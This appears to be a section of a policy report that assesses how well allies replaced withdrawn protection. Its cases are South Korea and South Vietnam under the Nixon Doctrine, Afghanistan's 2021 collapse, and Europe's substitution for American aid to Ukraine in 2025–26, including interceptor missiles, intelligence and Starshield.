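### Did the replacement succeed?

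Indonesia did not attack Malaysia or Singapore after 1971, but it had stopped fighting in 1966, before Britain announced a withdrawal date or Singapore conscripted anyone. General Suharto, who took power from Sukarno, ended confrontation for his own reasons. Britain's planners had decided to cut their forces only after peace with Indonesia, so Britain withdrew when there was little left to deter. Fifty years without an attack are therefore weak evidence that the Five Power Arrangements deter anyone.

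Malaysia is a slightly better test. Singapore feared it, they had recently quarrelled over the barracks, and the British were no longer there to calm disputes, yet the two countries did not fight. Singapore's army, the joint air defence system and the regular meetings may all have helped keep the peace. But the countries also traded heavily with each other, and MINDEF's historians call it a "moot point" whether the early friction would have faded anyway.

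Britain's old treaty commitment was never fully replaced, because no member of the Arrangements made as strong a promise. The gap was short for functions that the local states could buy or train for themselves. The joint air defence system was formally operating before the British Far East Command left at the end of October 1971. By then Singapore had a conscript army, some six years after starting with two battalions.

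The announced deadline helped Southeast Asia adjust to Britain's withdrawal. Singapore could negotiate aid while Britain still wanted a dignified exit, and the dockyard could begin its conversion years before the navy left. The five governments also had a date by which they had to agree on new defence arrangements. But the date Wilson chose was about four years earlier than the one Singapore had planned for, and the country coped partly because it had begun building an army before the announcement. In the Gulf, the notice helped the shah at least as much as it helped the emirates, because he knew when British protection would end and the ruler of Ras al-Khaimah had no other protector.

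## South Korea and South Vietnam after the United States cut back

In July 1969, President Richard Nixon told reporters on Guam that the United States would expect its Asian allies to do more for their own defense, a policy that became known as the Nixon Doctrine. South Korea and South Vietnam are useful cases for judging it because each faced a communist state in the other half of a divided country, and the United States had trained and armed both their armies. The United States withdrew one division from South Korea and kept most of its other help in place. In South Vietnam, it withdrew its troops, then its air power, then much of its funding, and the country fell in 1975.

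### What Nixon said at Guam

In *Informal Remarks in Guam With Newsmen*, Nixon (1969) said the United States would keep its treaty commitments but would expect Asian countries to take growing responsibility for their internal security and their military defence, except against a major power with nuclear weapons. He feared that dependent allies would draw the United States into more wars like Vietnam, and he thought that allies who could always call for help would never learn to look after themselves.

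Hoff (2021) summarises the bargain as continued American economic and military aid, with allies supplying the manpower. Both allies already had plenty of manpower, but Nixon didn't say at Guam who would supply the aircraft, intelligence and logistics that their soldiers relied on.

Nixon was speaking informally on Guam, and reporters could not quote him directly. According to a note by the Office of the Historian, Henry Kissinger told journalists in Bangkok four days later that no text of the remarks was available, although the administration stood fully behind them. Allies therefore had to wait for decisions about particular countries to learn what the doctrine meant.

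### A division leaves South Korea

In March 1970, Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea by the middle of 1971. His order, archived as the CIA's *U.S. Programs in Korea* (1970), offered an average of $200 million a year in military aid over five years, if Congress agreed. Nixon also told officials to consult President Park Chung-hee in a way that would make the withdrawal seem to be Park's idea.

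Park, a general who had taken power in a coup in 1961, refused this role. He had sent tens of thousands of troops to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam and did not expect to lose an American division in return. He publicised the dispute at home to try to delay any withdrawal until after his election in May 1971. Kissinger expected him to soften if the United States first paid for a major modernisation of his forces, which might cost $2 billion or more. In *Letter From President Nixon to Korean President Park*, sent in July 1970, Nixon promised extra aid but kept to his withdrawal date and again invited Park to present the decision to Koreans himself. Kissinger wrote "I feel sorry for Park" on a staff memorandum about the letter.

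The 7th Infantry Division left in 1971. The remaining American division, the 2nd, moved back from most of its stretch of the border, and South Korean troops took over. Replacing American troops with South Korean ones was the easiest kind of substitution. According to *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, Park intended to keep about 600,000 men under arms indefinitely, so the departing Americans equalled about 3% of his forces. He also told Laird he hoped the United States would keep its capability in Korea until his country was self-sufficient.

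### The modernisation plan

The compensation plan covered American fiscal years 1971 to 1975. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 129* put the total at $1.5 billion in grants, surplus equipment and other free transfers. No more than $1.25 billion of it could be new money, and officials were to reduce that sum as far as possible by selling weapons for cash or on credit.

Congress cut military aid to South Korea faster than the administration had planned. From 1971 to 1974 the administration asked for $992 million in grants and got $680 million, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *NSSM 211*, a file on a review of Korean aid in late 1974. For fiscal 1974 it had planned $241 million in grants, but $78 million became available. With one year of the plan left, $500 million of the plan's new money was still unfunded. Congress was cutting military aid everywhere,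 and Cambodia needed a growing share of what remained. Some members also objected to Park's treatment of his opponents. A White House memorandum in the file advised the president not to promise Seoul any specific sum he might be unable to deliver.

The allies dealt with the shortfall by replacing grants with loans. In fiscal 1974 South Korea readily accepted nearly $57 million in credit for American weapons, more than twice what the United States had planned to lend. In January 1975 President Gerald Ford ordered officials to complete the plan early, as a sign of American commitment, and to speed up the move from grants to credit, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Korea (8)*. South Korea could afford this because its economy had been growing about 11% a year. In *Force Planning and Budgetary Implications of U.S. Withdrawal from Korea*, a study for the Congressional Budget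 Office, Bloomfield (1978) judged the plan largely a success, though late.

South Korea then began paying for a plan of its own, the Force Improvement Plan of mid-1975. It was priced at $5.5 billion, more than three times as much as the American plan, and covered fighters, air defence, tanks, anti-tank missiles, artillery and reserve stocks. Saigon had fallen that April, and Park said he wanted South Korea to be independent of American support within five years. In July the government introduced a special defence tax, which it kept until 1990.

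The tax raised Korean won, but Seoul needed dollars to buy the most advanced weapons. It therefore still relied on American credit, which Congress set at $275 million for fiscal 1978. Local factories reduced this need. By 1978 they made half of the military equipment South Korea used, including rifles, mortars and patrol boats, and were rebuilding old American tanks. Some observers expected the country to make nearly everything except aircraft and specialised electronics by the early 1980s, but Bloomfield thought this optimistic.

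### Park's nuclear programme

Park had begun to doubt the American promise to fight, which money and factories could not replace, so he sought nuclear weapons as a substitute. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) cites research by the historian Se Young Jang that identifies the withdrawal of 1970–71 as "a major catalyst" of his decision. Park was also unhappy with cautious American responses to North Korean attacks in 1968 and 1969. On this account, he started a secret effort, the 890 Project, in the early 1970s. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes a CIA report that dates his authorisation to late 1974. The later date would weaken the link to the division's withdrawal, but not the link to Park's wider fear of abandonment.

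American officials began to uncover South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in 1974. They learned that the country was negotiating to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Korean officials called it a small research facility. An American official calculated that in a year of uninterrupted operation the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. Park had reportedly told his scientists to build a bomb by 1977. American estimates of when they could succeed ranged from 1980 to the mid-1980s.

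The United States pressed both South Korea and its suppliers. Canada made the sale of a reactor conditional on Seoul ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in April 1975. France said it would not object if South Korea cancelled the plant, provided that somebody covered the French company's termination costs. In July 1975, *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* set out a proposed warning to Seoul that the plant could jeopardise American help with civil nuclear power, particularly a pending loan for a reactor. In September, the South Korean foreign ministry rejected the first demand to cancel. By January 1976 Park had ended the talks with France, and that December he suspended the wider programme.

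The United States could threaten Park's reactor loan, and ultimately the whole alliance, only because he still needed both. Had it left completely, he would also have had a stronger reason to build the bomb. According to *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers*, Park told the *Washington Post* in June 1975 that his country would have to develop its own weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. South Korea had nobody else to ask for extended nuclear deterrence, whereas Europeans can at least ask France and Britain.

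### Carter's withdrawal plan

President Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 intending to withdraw the rest of the American ground combat troops from South Korea. In *Transfer of Defense Articles to the Republic of Korea*, he told Congress that 6,000 men would leave by the end of 1978 and the last in 1981 or 1982. American air units would stay, with a small army element for communications, intelligence and logistics. He proposed to give South Korea equipment worth $800 million, and his administration planned a further $1.4 billion in arms sales over five years.

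The 2nd Division had 14,000 men and, with its support units, made up less than 5% of the American and South Korean troops in the country. Bloomfield concluded that it did not materially affect the military balance and that the United States kept it there mainly for political reasons and for deterrence. Soldiers in that position serve as a tripwire, because a North Korean attack would kill Americans in the first hours and an American president would find it very hard to stay out of the war.

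Park asked for all the compensation to arrive before the last troops left, as Wampler (2017) recounts in *How Do You Solve a Problem like (South) Korea?*. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, could not promise that, because Congress controlled the money. When Congress seemed unlikely to approve the equipment transfer in 1978, Carter slowed the withdrawal. One combat battalion would leave that December, and two others would wait until 1979, according to his statement archived by the American Presidency Project.

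In 1979, new intelligence led American analysts to estimate that North Korea's ground forces were about 70% stronger than they had thought in 1977. Their estimate of tanks and assault guns rose from 1,900 to 2,800, and of divisions and brigades from 29 to 37. Carter's advisers, many of whom had opposed the withdrawal from the start, used these figures to argue against it. *US Withdrawal*, Rich's insider account from the State Department's Korea desk, describes how senior diplomats and Pentagon officials managed the policy with the aim of reversing it.

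Carter and Park argued when they met in Seoul in June 1979. Carter complained that Park would accept no change in American troop numbers, although the troops involved were about half of 1% of the forces available to defend South Korea, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1979). He asked whether Park also wanted to keep the nuclear umbrella, and Park said yes (part of the exchange appears in The Korea Times, 2021). Afterwards the United States suspended further withdrawals until 1981, and Park agreed to spend more on defence. Carter lost the 1980 election, and his successor, Ronald Reagan, dropped the withdrawal plan.

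The new estimates also undermined an earlier judgement about the first withdrawal. The American review of 1974 expressed confidence that South Korea could repel the North with only limited American air and naval support. In 1979 a Pentagon analysis found that, until 1985, the United States might have to send substantial ground forces to prevent a defeat. By the 1974 assessment, the transition gap had closed within about three years of the 7th Division's departure, but by the 1979 assessment it would last about fourteen. The assessment changed because the United States had recounted North Korea's forces, not because South Korea had grown weaker.

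| Function | What South Korea had replaced by about 1979 | What it still borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Forces | Nearly all the infantry, and half its equipment from local production | Air and naval reinforcement, and ground troops against a larger attack |
| Promise to fight | Nothing, after Park gave up the bomb | The treaty, the tripwire and the nuclear umbrella |
| Command and enablers | A share in a combined headquarters, set up in 1978 | An American commander, advanced intelligence, much of the logistics for a long war |
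| Funding | Most of its defence spending | Dollar credit for advanced weapons |

Bloomfield described South Korea's own communications and command structure as inefficient, and its troops could not yet operate much of the electronic equipment that American units used for intelligence. South Korea also relied on American reinforcements on a scale it could not have afforded itself in the 1970s. In August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in a dispute over cutting down a tree near the border. An American fighter squadron arrived from Okinawa the next day, bombers came from Idaho within 15 hours of a decision to send them, and an aircraft carrier followed within three days.

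### South Vietnam learns to fight the American way

In South Vietnam the United States was withdrawing from a war. American troop numbers peaked at over 540,000 in 1969 and fell to about 24,000 by the end of 1972. Under a policy the administration called Vietnamization, the United States trained and equipped South Vietnam's forces to take over the fighting. Those forces grew to about 1.1 million men, including local militias. In late 1972 the United States rushed in aircraft, tanks and artillery before a ceasefire could limit deliveries. South Vietnam then had about 2,000 aircraft and helicopters, one of the largest air forces in the world.

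South Vietnam's army fought by moving troops in helicopters, resupplying remote bases by air and calling in heavy firepower when it met the enemy. This required fuel, spare parts and skilled mechanics every day. American units and contractors had supplied much of this, and South Vietnam had neither the industry nor the tax revenue to take over. Building a maintenance organisation for hundreds of helicopters also takes years, compared with months to train a rifleman.

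The first large test came in February 1971, when South Vietnamese troops crossed into Laos to cut the enemy's supply route. Congress had barred American ground troops and advisers from going with them, but the United States still provided helicopter transport and air strikes. The South Vietnamese retreated with heavy losses, and the United States lost about a hundred helicopters supporting them. South Vietnamese officers struggled to direct the air strikes without American advisers on the ground.

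North Vietnam invaded with tanks and heavy artillery at the end of March 1972. South Vietnam lost the northern city of Quang Tri in May but held An Loc, north of Saigon, and Kontum, in the Central Highlands. Its troops retook Quang Tri in September. Few American combat troops remained, so the South Vietnamese did nearly all the ground fighting, and this looked like a success for Vietnamization. But American advisers were still working with South Vietnamese units, and the United States had brought in about 200 B-52 bombers, along with carriers and fighter squadrons. At An Loc, B-52s broke up attacks on the surrounded garrison, which depended on airdropped supplies.

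So the campaign showed that South Vietnamese infantry could hold with American air power, but it did not test whether they could hold without it. South Vietnam's own air force could not replace that support. It had many light attack aircraft but no heavy bombers, and North Vietnam's new shoulder-fired missiles forced South Vietnamese pilots to fly higher, where they bombed less accurately.

The Paris peace agreement of January 1973 ended the direct American role but let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South. Nixon had privately assured President Nguyen Van Thieu that he would respond with full force if the North broke the agreement. Congress took that option away by banning American combat operations in Indochina from 15 August 1973. American military aid then fell from about $2.3 billion in fiscal 1973 to about $1 billion in 1974 and $700 million in 1975. Oil prices had roughly quadrupled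 in the meantime, so each dollar of aid bought less fuel.

North Vietnam captured Phuoc Long province, north of Saigon, in January 1975, and the United States did not respond. North Vietnamese forces attacked Ban Me Thuot in the Central Highlands on 10 March. Four days later Thieu ordered his regular troops to abandon most of the highlands, and their retreat along a neglected road became a rout. Hue and Da Nang fell before the end of the month. Saigon fell on 30 April, ending the 55-day final campaign.

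### Aid cuts or bad government?

Nixon and Kissinger later blamed Congress for South Vietnam's defeat. The best evidence for their view comes from Van Tien Dung, the North Vietnamese general who commanded the final offensive. He wrote in his memoir that shortages had cut South Vietnam's firepower by nearly 60% and its mobility by half, and that Thieu had to fight "a poor man's war". South Vietnamese commanders rationed shells and put aircraft into storage because they could not keep them flying. Dung had reason to credit his own side's successes rather than the enemy's shortages, so his admission carries some weight.

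Critics of Thieu's government argue that a lack of money does not explain why the army collapsed. North Vietnam captured hundreds of working aircraft and armoured vehicles, along with large stocks of ammunition. Thieu had chosen many senior commanders for their loyalty to him, and some officers collected the pay of soldiers who did not exist. In a 1974 American survey, more than 90% of the soldiers questioned could not support their families on their pay. Thieu himself decided to withdraw from the highlands, and his generals had only a few days to plan the move. The government had also never won the loyalty of much of the countryside, which may help explain why soldiers left their posts to look for their families once they thought the war was lost.

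In April 1975, South Vietnam's 18th Division held the town of Xuan Loc for nearly two weeks against a much larger force, despite having the same shortages as other units. Its commander, Le Minh Dao, had stayed with his men, and the army had moved the soldiers' families to safety. One well-led division could not have saved the country, but its stand suggests that shortages alone did not cause the rout elsewhere.

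The opposite comparison is with 1972. South Vietnam already had the same president and most of the army features that critics blame for the 1975 defeat, including corruption, but it survived a heavier initial attack. The largest difference was American air power. This fits neither side's account well, because the aid that Congress refused could not have bought that air power. The extra $300 million that Ford requested in January 1975 would have gone on ammunition, fuel and parts for South Vietnam's existing forces, and the United States was not selling B-52s.

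*The Fall of South Vietnam* (1978), by Stephen Hosmer, Konrad Kellen and Brian Jenkins, helps connect the two explanations. It collects the accounts of 27 former South Vietnamese military and civilian leaders, who blamed American abandonment but also their own leadership and corruption. Many had believed until very late that American bombers would return. A government that believed this had little reason to redesign its army to fight without them, or to give up remote territory in good order while it still could. Thieu finally gave up that territory in the middle of an enemy offensive.

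South Korea had advantages that no American policy could have given South Vietnam. When Nixon spoke at Guam, it had a fast-growing economy, a defended border that an enemy could not easily go around, and 16 years of armistice behind it. It could tolerate late deliveries because its supply depots were not under attack. In fiscal 1974 South Vietnam received roughly ten times as much American military aid as South Korea, and it lost the war the following year. But the United States also withdrew different forces from each country. In South Korea it removed infantry, which its ally had plenty of, and left aircraft, intelligence and command in place. In South Vietnam it eventually removed the aircraft, intelligence and command as well, although it had taught the South Vietnamese army to depend on them.

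### Afghanistan in 2021

The United States built another such army in Afghanistan after 2001, spending nearly $90 billion on the country's security forces. They officially had about 300,000 members, but commanders padded the rolls there too. The forces collapsed within weeks in the summer of 2021, and the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, before the last American troops had left.

In *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) named the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors as the most important near-term cause of the collapse. The United States made that decision in its February 2020 agreement with the Taliban, and President Joe Biden confirmed it in April 2021. The agreement also led to far fewer American air strikes, which Afghan soldiers in isolated outposts had relied on when the Taliban attacked.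 SIGAR counted 7,423 strikes in 2019 and 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came in the two months before the agreement was signed.

Afghanistan had its own air force, but contractors kept it flying. In early 2021, American trainers judged that without them none of its aircraft types would remain effective in combat for more than a few months. Part of the problem was that the United States had been replacing the air force's old Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters with American Black Hawks. Afghan mechanics could do most of the maintenance on the Mi-17s, but contractors did all of it on the Black Hawks. After the contractors left, some tried to guide Afghan mechanics through repairs by video call. As aircraft stopped flying, bases ran short of ammunition and food, and the wounded could not get out.

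South Vietnam's collapse had suggested this mechanism. Soldiers can defend an outpost if they expect help within the hour. Once they stop expecting it, surrender becomes sensible even for those who still have rifles and ammunition, and each surrender leaves the next outpost more exposed. The failure can therefore spread much faster than supplies run out, and nobody could foresee it by counting men and weapons.

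Besides the missing enablers, SIGAR blamed President Ashraf Ghani for replacing commanders often and favouring loyalists, and his government for having no workable national security plan. These complaints resemble the ones about Thieu. The communist government that the Soviet Union left behind in Kabul in 1989 also had little legitimacy, but it survived for three years without Soviet troops. Moscow kept sending fuel, weapons and money until the end of 1991, and the government fell the following April. Bad government may determine whether a force can ever fight without outside help, but the timing of its collapse depends more on the loss of supplies and air support.

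Early in 2021 NATO's mission in Afghanistan had about 9,600 troops, of whom about 2,500 were American. Britain's defence secretary, Ben Wallace, asked other members about staying without the United States and found almost no interest. These allies had the infantry, but the mission relied on the United States for much of its air support, intelligence, transport and medical evacuation. (Europe's defence at home depends on American command, which is the same problem on a larger scale.) The allies needed American help even to leave. About 6,000 American troops held Kabul airport during the evacuation, and when European leaders asked Biden on 24 August to stay past the end of the month, he refused. Britain's last troops flew out four days later, leaving behind some of the Afghans they had come to collect.

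## Europe's replacement of American aid to Ukraine, 2025 and 2026

NATO's other members had almost no interest in staying in Afghanistan without the United States, but European governments chose to keep supporting Ukraine. After President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States stopped giving Ukraine new aid, and European donors raised their spending enough to keep the year's total close to its old level. They had much less success replacing American interceptor missiles, satellites and intelligence, for which Ukraine still relied on the United States in late 2026.

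Ukraine had no defence treaty with the United States, so this case is about replacing American money, weapons and enablers rather than a promise to fight. The money is unusually well documented because the Kiel Institute, a German economic research institute, has tracked aid to Ukraine from 40 countries since early 2022.

### What the United States had supplied

By early 2025 the United States had provided €64 billion in military aid and €50 billion in financial and humanitarian aid, according to the Kiel Institute. Europe had provided €62 billion in military aid and €70 billion in financial and humanitarian aid. Most American financial aid came as grants, while the European Union (EU) mainly lent money on easy terms. The last American package, worth $500 million, came from the outgoing Biden administration on 9 January 2025 and included air-defence missiles and equipment for F-16 fighters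 (Kiel Institute).

American companies had also made many of the weapons that other countries donated. *Ukraine Aid* (Irto, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) sorted the main donated weapons by country of manufacture, not donor. The United States had produced 86% of the rocket artillery donated to Ukraine, 82% of the howitzer ammunition and 70% of the long-range air-defence systems. It can also forbid buyers to pass American weapons on to other countries, so a complete break could have blocked some European donations too.

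Trump did not go that far. Weapons that the Biden administration had ordered kept arriving, apart from short interruptions, and in May 2025 the United States approved major new arms sales, which Ukraine had to finance itself.

### Commitments and allocations

Aid totals can differ by tens of billions of euros depending on what they include. A commitment is any aid a government has promised, including sums for future years that it has not yet assigned. An allocation is aid it has delivered or set aside for a specific purpose, such as a particular weapons package. The Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* listed €156 billion in European commitments by July 2023. Seven months later, European allocations had reached only €89.9 billion (*Ukraine Support Tracker*, 2024).

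Germany's government reports €100 billion in bilateral aid to Ukraine, but the Kiel Institute found that €35.9 billion of this was spending inside Germany, mostly on refugees, and €22 billion was military aid promised for future years. The remaining €41.7 billion includes €11.6 billion budgeted for weapons in 2026. Nobody outside the German government knows how much of that it has spent, though The New Voice of Ukraine's *Only €41.7B of Germany's €100B Ukraine aid reached the country, Kiel finds* (2026) treats the full €41.7 billion as aid that has arrived.

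Even allocated aid may be years from delivery, because a missile can count as allocated once a donor pays for it, whether or not the factory has built it. The allocation figures therefore show fairly well how quickly Europe replaced American money, but they can make it look as if Europe replaced American weapons faster than it did.

### How Europe made up the total

The table gives allocations in billions of euros. The American figures come from Zaikova's *Military aid to Ukraine from the US in 2025 decreased by 99%*, and the European ones from Minval Politika's *Кильский институт*, a Russian-language summary of the same Kiel data. The European average for financial and humanitarian aid is calculated from the 59% rise the Kiel Institute reported.

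| Donor and type of aid | Yearly average, 2022–24 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, military | 17.3 | 0.4 |
| United States, financial and humanitarian | 13.3 | 0 |
| Europe, military | 17 to 18 | 29 |
| Europe, financial and humanitarian | about 25 | about 39 |

Irto and colleagues earlier put average American aid of all kinds at €38 billion a year, well above the €30.6 billion here, so comparisons are safer within one edition of the data.

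Measured by average monthly aid, Europe closed the transition gap in funding in under four months. In March and April 2025 it allocated €10.4 billion in military aid and €9.8 billion in other aid, its highest total for any two months of the war. That brought average monthly aid for January to April slightly above the 2022–24 level, according to the Kiel Institute.

The gap in military aid soon reopened. Military aid fell by 43% in the summer, and the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2025) described new European allocations that autumn as far too small to offset the American halt. Over all of 2025, military aid from all donors was 13% below the 2022–24 average, and financial and humanitarian aid was about 5% below it, according to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine support after 4 years of war* (2026). Governments had mostly funded aid through separate packages, and they had no obligation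 to renew it when a package ended.

Five countries gave about 84% of Europe's military aid to Ukraine in 2025: Germany (about €9 billion), Britain (€5.4 billion), Sweden (€3.7 billion), Norway (€3.6 billion) and Denmark (€2.6 billion). Northern Europe, with 8% of the donors' combined GDP, provided roughly a third of the military aid, while southern Europe, with 19%, provided 3%. Eastern Europe's share of military aid fell from 17% in 2022 to 2% in 2025.

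Under Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, the largest economies should pay more than their share. Here, small, rich northern countries did so instead. Fear of Russia explains only part of this, because Poland and Romania are at least as exposed as Denmark. Eastern countries had given away much of their Soviet-made equipment early in the war and were now spending heavily on their own forces.

### Joint borrowing

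The burden of financial aid was spread more evenly because more of the aid came from EU institutions, which supplied about half of Europe's financial and humanitarian aid in 2022 and almost 90% in 2025. The EU raises the money by borrowing jointly, and members back the debt roughly in proportion to their GDP. NATO's infrastructure fund similarly divided contributions among members by fixed percentages.

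In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion over 2026 and 2027 for its budget and defence. Ukraine has to repay the loan only if Russia pays it reparations. But reluctant members can delay joint borrowing, and the loan was blocked for months until its formal approval in April 2026. From January to April, Europe's financial and humanitarian aid averaged €500 million a month, less than a fifth of the 2025 rate (Jurnalul's *Ajutoarele non-militare ale Europei pentru Ucraina în 2026*).

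Once the loan started, EU institutions allocated nearly €11 billion in two months, including €4.3 billion for the military, according to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2026). Over the first half of 2026, European military aid almost matched the previous year's level, but financial and humanitarian aid was still 41% lower.

Funding for 2027 was unsettled at the end of November. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had said that Ukraine would need another €70 billion, and the European Commission had proposed up to €45 billion (news.at's *EU zahlt Kiew Milliardensumme für Abwehrkampf aus* (2026)). EU leaders met on 26 and 27 November but had yet to persuade Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, and they planned to return to the question in mid-December. In Germany, the largest European donor, support for military aid had fallen from 59% to 46% in a year, according to a survey in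 Fakti.bg's *As Brussels prepares billions for Ukraine, Germans increasingly oppose it* (2026).

### Paying for American weapons

In July 2025 Trump and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, agreed on a scheme called the Prioritised Ukraine Requirements List (PURL). Ukraine lists what it needs, the United States assembles packages mainly from its own stockpiles, and other countries pay. Eight countries joined by August and put in €1.9 billion, according to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2025). *Europe steps up* (Trebesch and Nishikawa, 2026) reports a total of €3.7 billion for 2025, which paid for items such as Patriot and HIMARS systems.

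American taxpayers had previously paid for these weapons, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that much of the American aid money went to factories in the United States. PURL could start within weeks because it changed who paid but kept the same supplier.

PURL also grew quickly. In September 2026 Rutte reported more than $10 billion in a year for PURL and ordinary American arms sales to Ukraine, including $3.5 billion from the EU loan (The Brussels Times' *NATO allies pour $10b into Ukraine aid as urgency mounts* (2026)). In November he complained that a handful of countries still covered most of the cost (Report.az's *NATO chief urges allies to share cost of arming Ukraine more fairly* (2026)). The burden is uneven here, as in the rest of Europe's military aid, because each government decides separately how much to contribute.

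European donors were also buying directly from American companies. In the first half of 2026 these purchases came to at least €3 billion, about 30% of what Europe ordered from industry for Ukraine. The share of European aid spent on American supplies was therefore rising in the second year after American aid stopped. Ukrainian factories were the main alternative, and by late 2025 they received 22% of donors' procurement. Drones accounted for much of the shift to Ukrainian factories, because Ukraine could make them quickly and cheaply without an American supplier.

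### The 0.12% estimate

*Defending Europe without the US* (Burilkov and Wolff, 2025) estimated that the EU could replace all American military aid to Ukraine by spending another 0.12% of its GDP. The United States had supplied €20 billion of the €42 billion in military aid that Ukraine received in 2024, and the estimate is that €20 billion divided by the EU's GDP of about €17 trillion. The paper, published jointly by the Brussels think tank Bruegel and the Kiel Institute, was mostly about the much larger cost of defending Europe itself.

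In 2025 European military aid was nearly €12 billion above its 2022–24 average, or about 0.07% of GDP on the same scale. The increase replaced a little over two-thirds of the average American contribution. Britain and Norway, which are outside the EU, provided almost a third of the European total. The estimated cost of replacing American aid looks about right, but Europe did not cover all of it.

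Irto and colleagues made a similar calculation for all types of aid and found that Europe would have to spend €82 billion a year to replace America's contribution. That was 0.21% of Europe's GDP, less than half the share Denmark was already giving. They found the largest shortfalls in France, Italy and Spain. To do its part, Italy would have had to raise its bilateral aid from €0.8 billion to €4.5 billion a year. In 2025 Europe allocated about €68 billion in total aid, and southern Europe's military aid was only about €0.9 billion.

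Matching the old total is also a modest standard. Bruegel's *International support to Ukraine is insufficient and declining* (2026) takes a much less favourable view than Trebesch and Nishikawa, who found that Europe had "almost offset" the loss of American aid. Both can be right, because even combined American and European aid had not been enough to stop Russia's advance before 2025.

More importantly, Burilkov and Wolff doubted whether Europe could replace American military aid without access to American industry. This was not tested in 2025 and 2026, because the United States kept selling weapons.

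### Interceptor missiles

European governments replaced most American funding within months because they could borrow or reallocate money as soon as they agreed to. New missile production takes years to start, and until then buyers can only draw on existing stocks or wait.

The Patriot air-defence system is the clearest example of American aid that Europe could not replace with money alone. It is one of very few systems in Ukraine that can reliably stop ballistic missiles, which fall too fast for cheaper defences. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 of the system's most advanced interceptors to all customers in 2025. Crews often fire two at each incoming missile, so a year's output could stop perhaps 300. Early in July 2025, the American defence department held back some deliveries to Ukraine, including Patriot missiles, out of concern for its own stocks, which European payments could not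 have enlarged. Trump reversed the decision within about a week.

Europe had its own system, the Franco-Italian SAMP/T, but only a few batteries and few missiles to spare. In January 2024, a group of European countries had ordered up to 1,000 older-type Patriot missiles from a joint venture that would make them in Germany, with first deliveries due about three years later. In August 2026, the Kiel Institute still judged that Europe had only limited alternatives to Patriot. The next month, Germany promised to deliver interceptors from its own armed forces' stocks to Ukraine before winter. This was quick, but it reduced Germany's stocks without increasing the total supply.

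### The suspension of American intelligence in March 2025

On 28 February 2025 Trump and Zelenskyy quarrelled on camera at the White House. Trump halted deliveries of military aid on 3 March, and two days later the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed a pause in intelligence sharing, which lasted about a week. The United States restored both on 11 March, after Ukraine agreed at talks in Saudi Arabia to accept a 30-day ceasefire if Russia did.

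American intelligence helped Ukraine find targets for long-range rockets and gave it earlier warning of missile launches. Accounts differed over how much of this help stopped, and some officials said that Ukraine still received information for purely defensive use. Maxar, an American satellite company, did confirm that the US government had suspended Ukraine's access to a government programme that supplied Maxar's imagery. Ukraine could not make up for the lost access by paying Maxar more.

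During the pause, around 8 March, Russian troops broke through Ukrainian lines in Russia's Kursk region, and within days they retook Sudzha, the main town Ukraine held there. Russian drones had been attacking the Ukrainians' only good supply road for weeks, and their position was already failing. Some Ukrainian soldiers blamed the defeat on the loss of American intelligence. The pause may have sped up the retreat or increased Ukrainian losses, but a week is too short to separate its effect from other causes.

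That same month, Irto and colleagues judged that American intelligence and satellite imagery would be hard to replace in the short term. They urged Europe to speed up its own systems, including IRIS², a planned EU satellite network for secure communications that was not due to be fully working until about 2030. France was better placed, having begun a military imaging programme more than a decade earlier. It launched the programme's third satellite on 6 March 2025, during the pause. Germany paid for Ukraine to receive radar images from satellites built by the Finnish company ICEYE.

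In January 2026 President Emmanuel Macron claimed that France supplied two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. Outsiders can't check this, and even an accurate share of the volume would be little help in identifying which kinds of intelligence were still missing. The United States had infrared satellites that could detect a missile launch within seconds, and Europe had none in service. European agencies may therefore have replaced much of the imagery and analysis while Ukraine still depended on the United States for early warning.

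### A service that Ukraine had under contract

A similar problem arose with communications in October 2026. Ukraine controls many drones through Starshield, the military version of the American company SpaceX's Starlink satellite network. From 14 October, terminals disconnected when moving faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. Ukraine's defence ministry announced on 24 October that service was back to normal, but by 12 November the limit had returned, according to Сега's *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (2026).

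Russia's newest jet-powered drones fly at about 330 to 600 kilometres an hour, so an interceptor limited to 160 can't catch them. A Ukrainian diplomat said that Ukrainian forces could now stop these drones only after they had entered Ukrainian-controlled territory (UNN, *Starshield restrictions in Ukraine continue*, 2026). A Ukrainian official claimed that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of the new limit (Katola, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*, 2026). SpaceX denied that it had changed anything.

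Nobody outside SpaceX and the US government could establish who was responsible for the October limit on Starshield. *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (Altman, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, had attributed it to the US military and the Trump administration. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk had ordered it himself. Some Ukrainian officials suspected pressure over the peace talks. The dispute was still unresolved on 2 December, when *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reported Ukraine's statement that SpaceX had cited a technical issue. Ukraine therefore did not know whether it had to persuade SpaceX or the US government.

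Ukraine is developing its own satellite network, but its officials acknowledge that the network won't come close to replacing SpaceX's. Ukraine's contract for access to Starshield is with the US government and ends in mid-2027. In November the Ukrainian chargé d'affaires in Washington said that talks on a new contract needed to begin (UNN's *Ukraine's contract for access to Starshield is nearing its end* (2026)).

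## European forces after the American cuts to NATO plans

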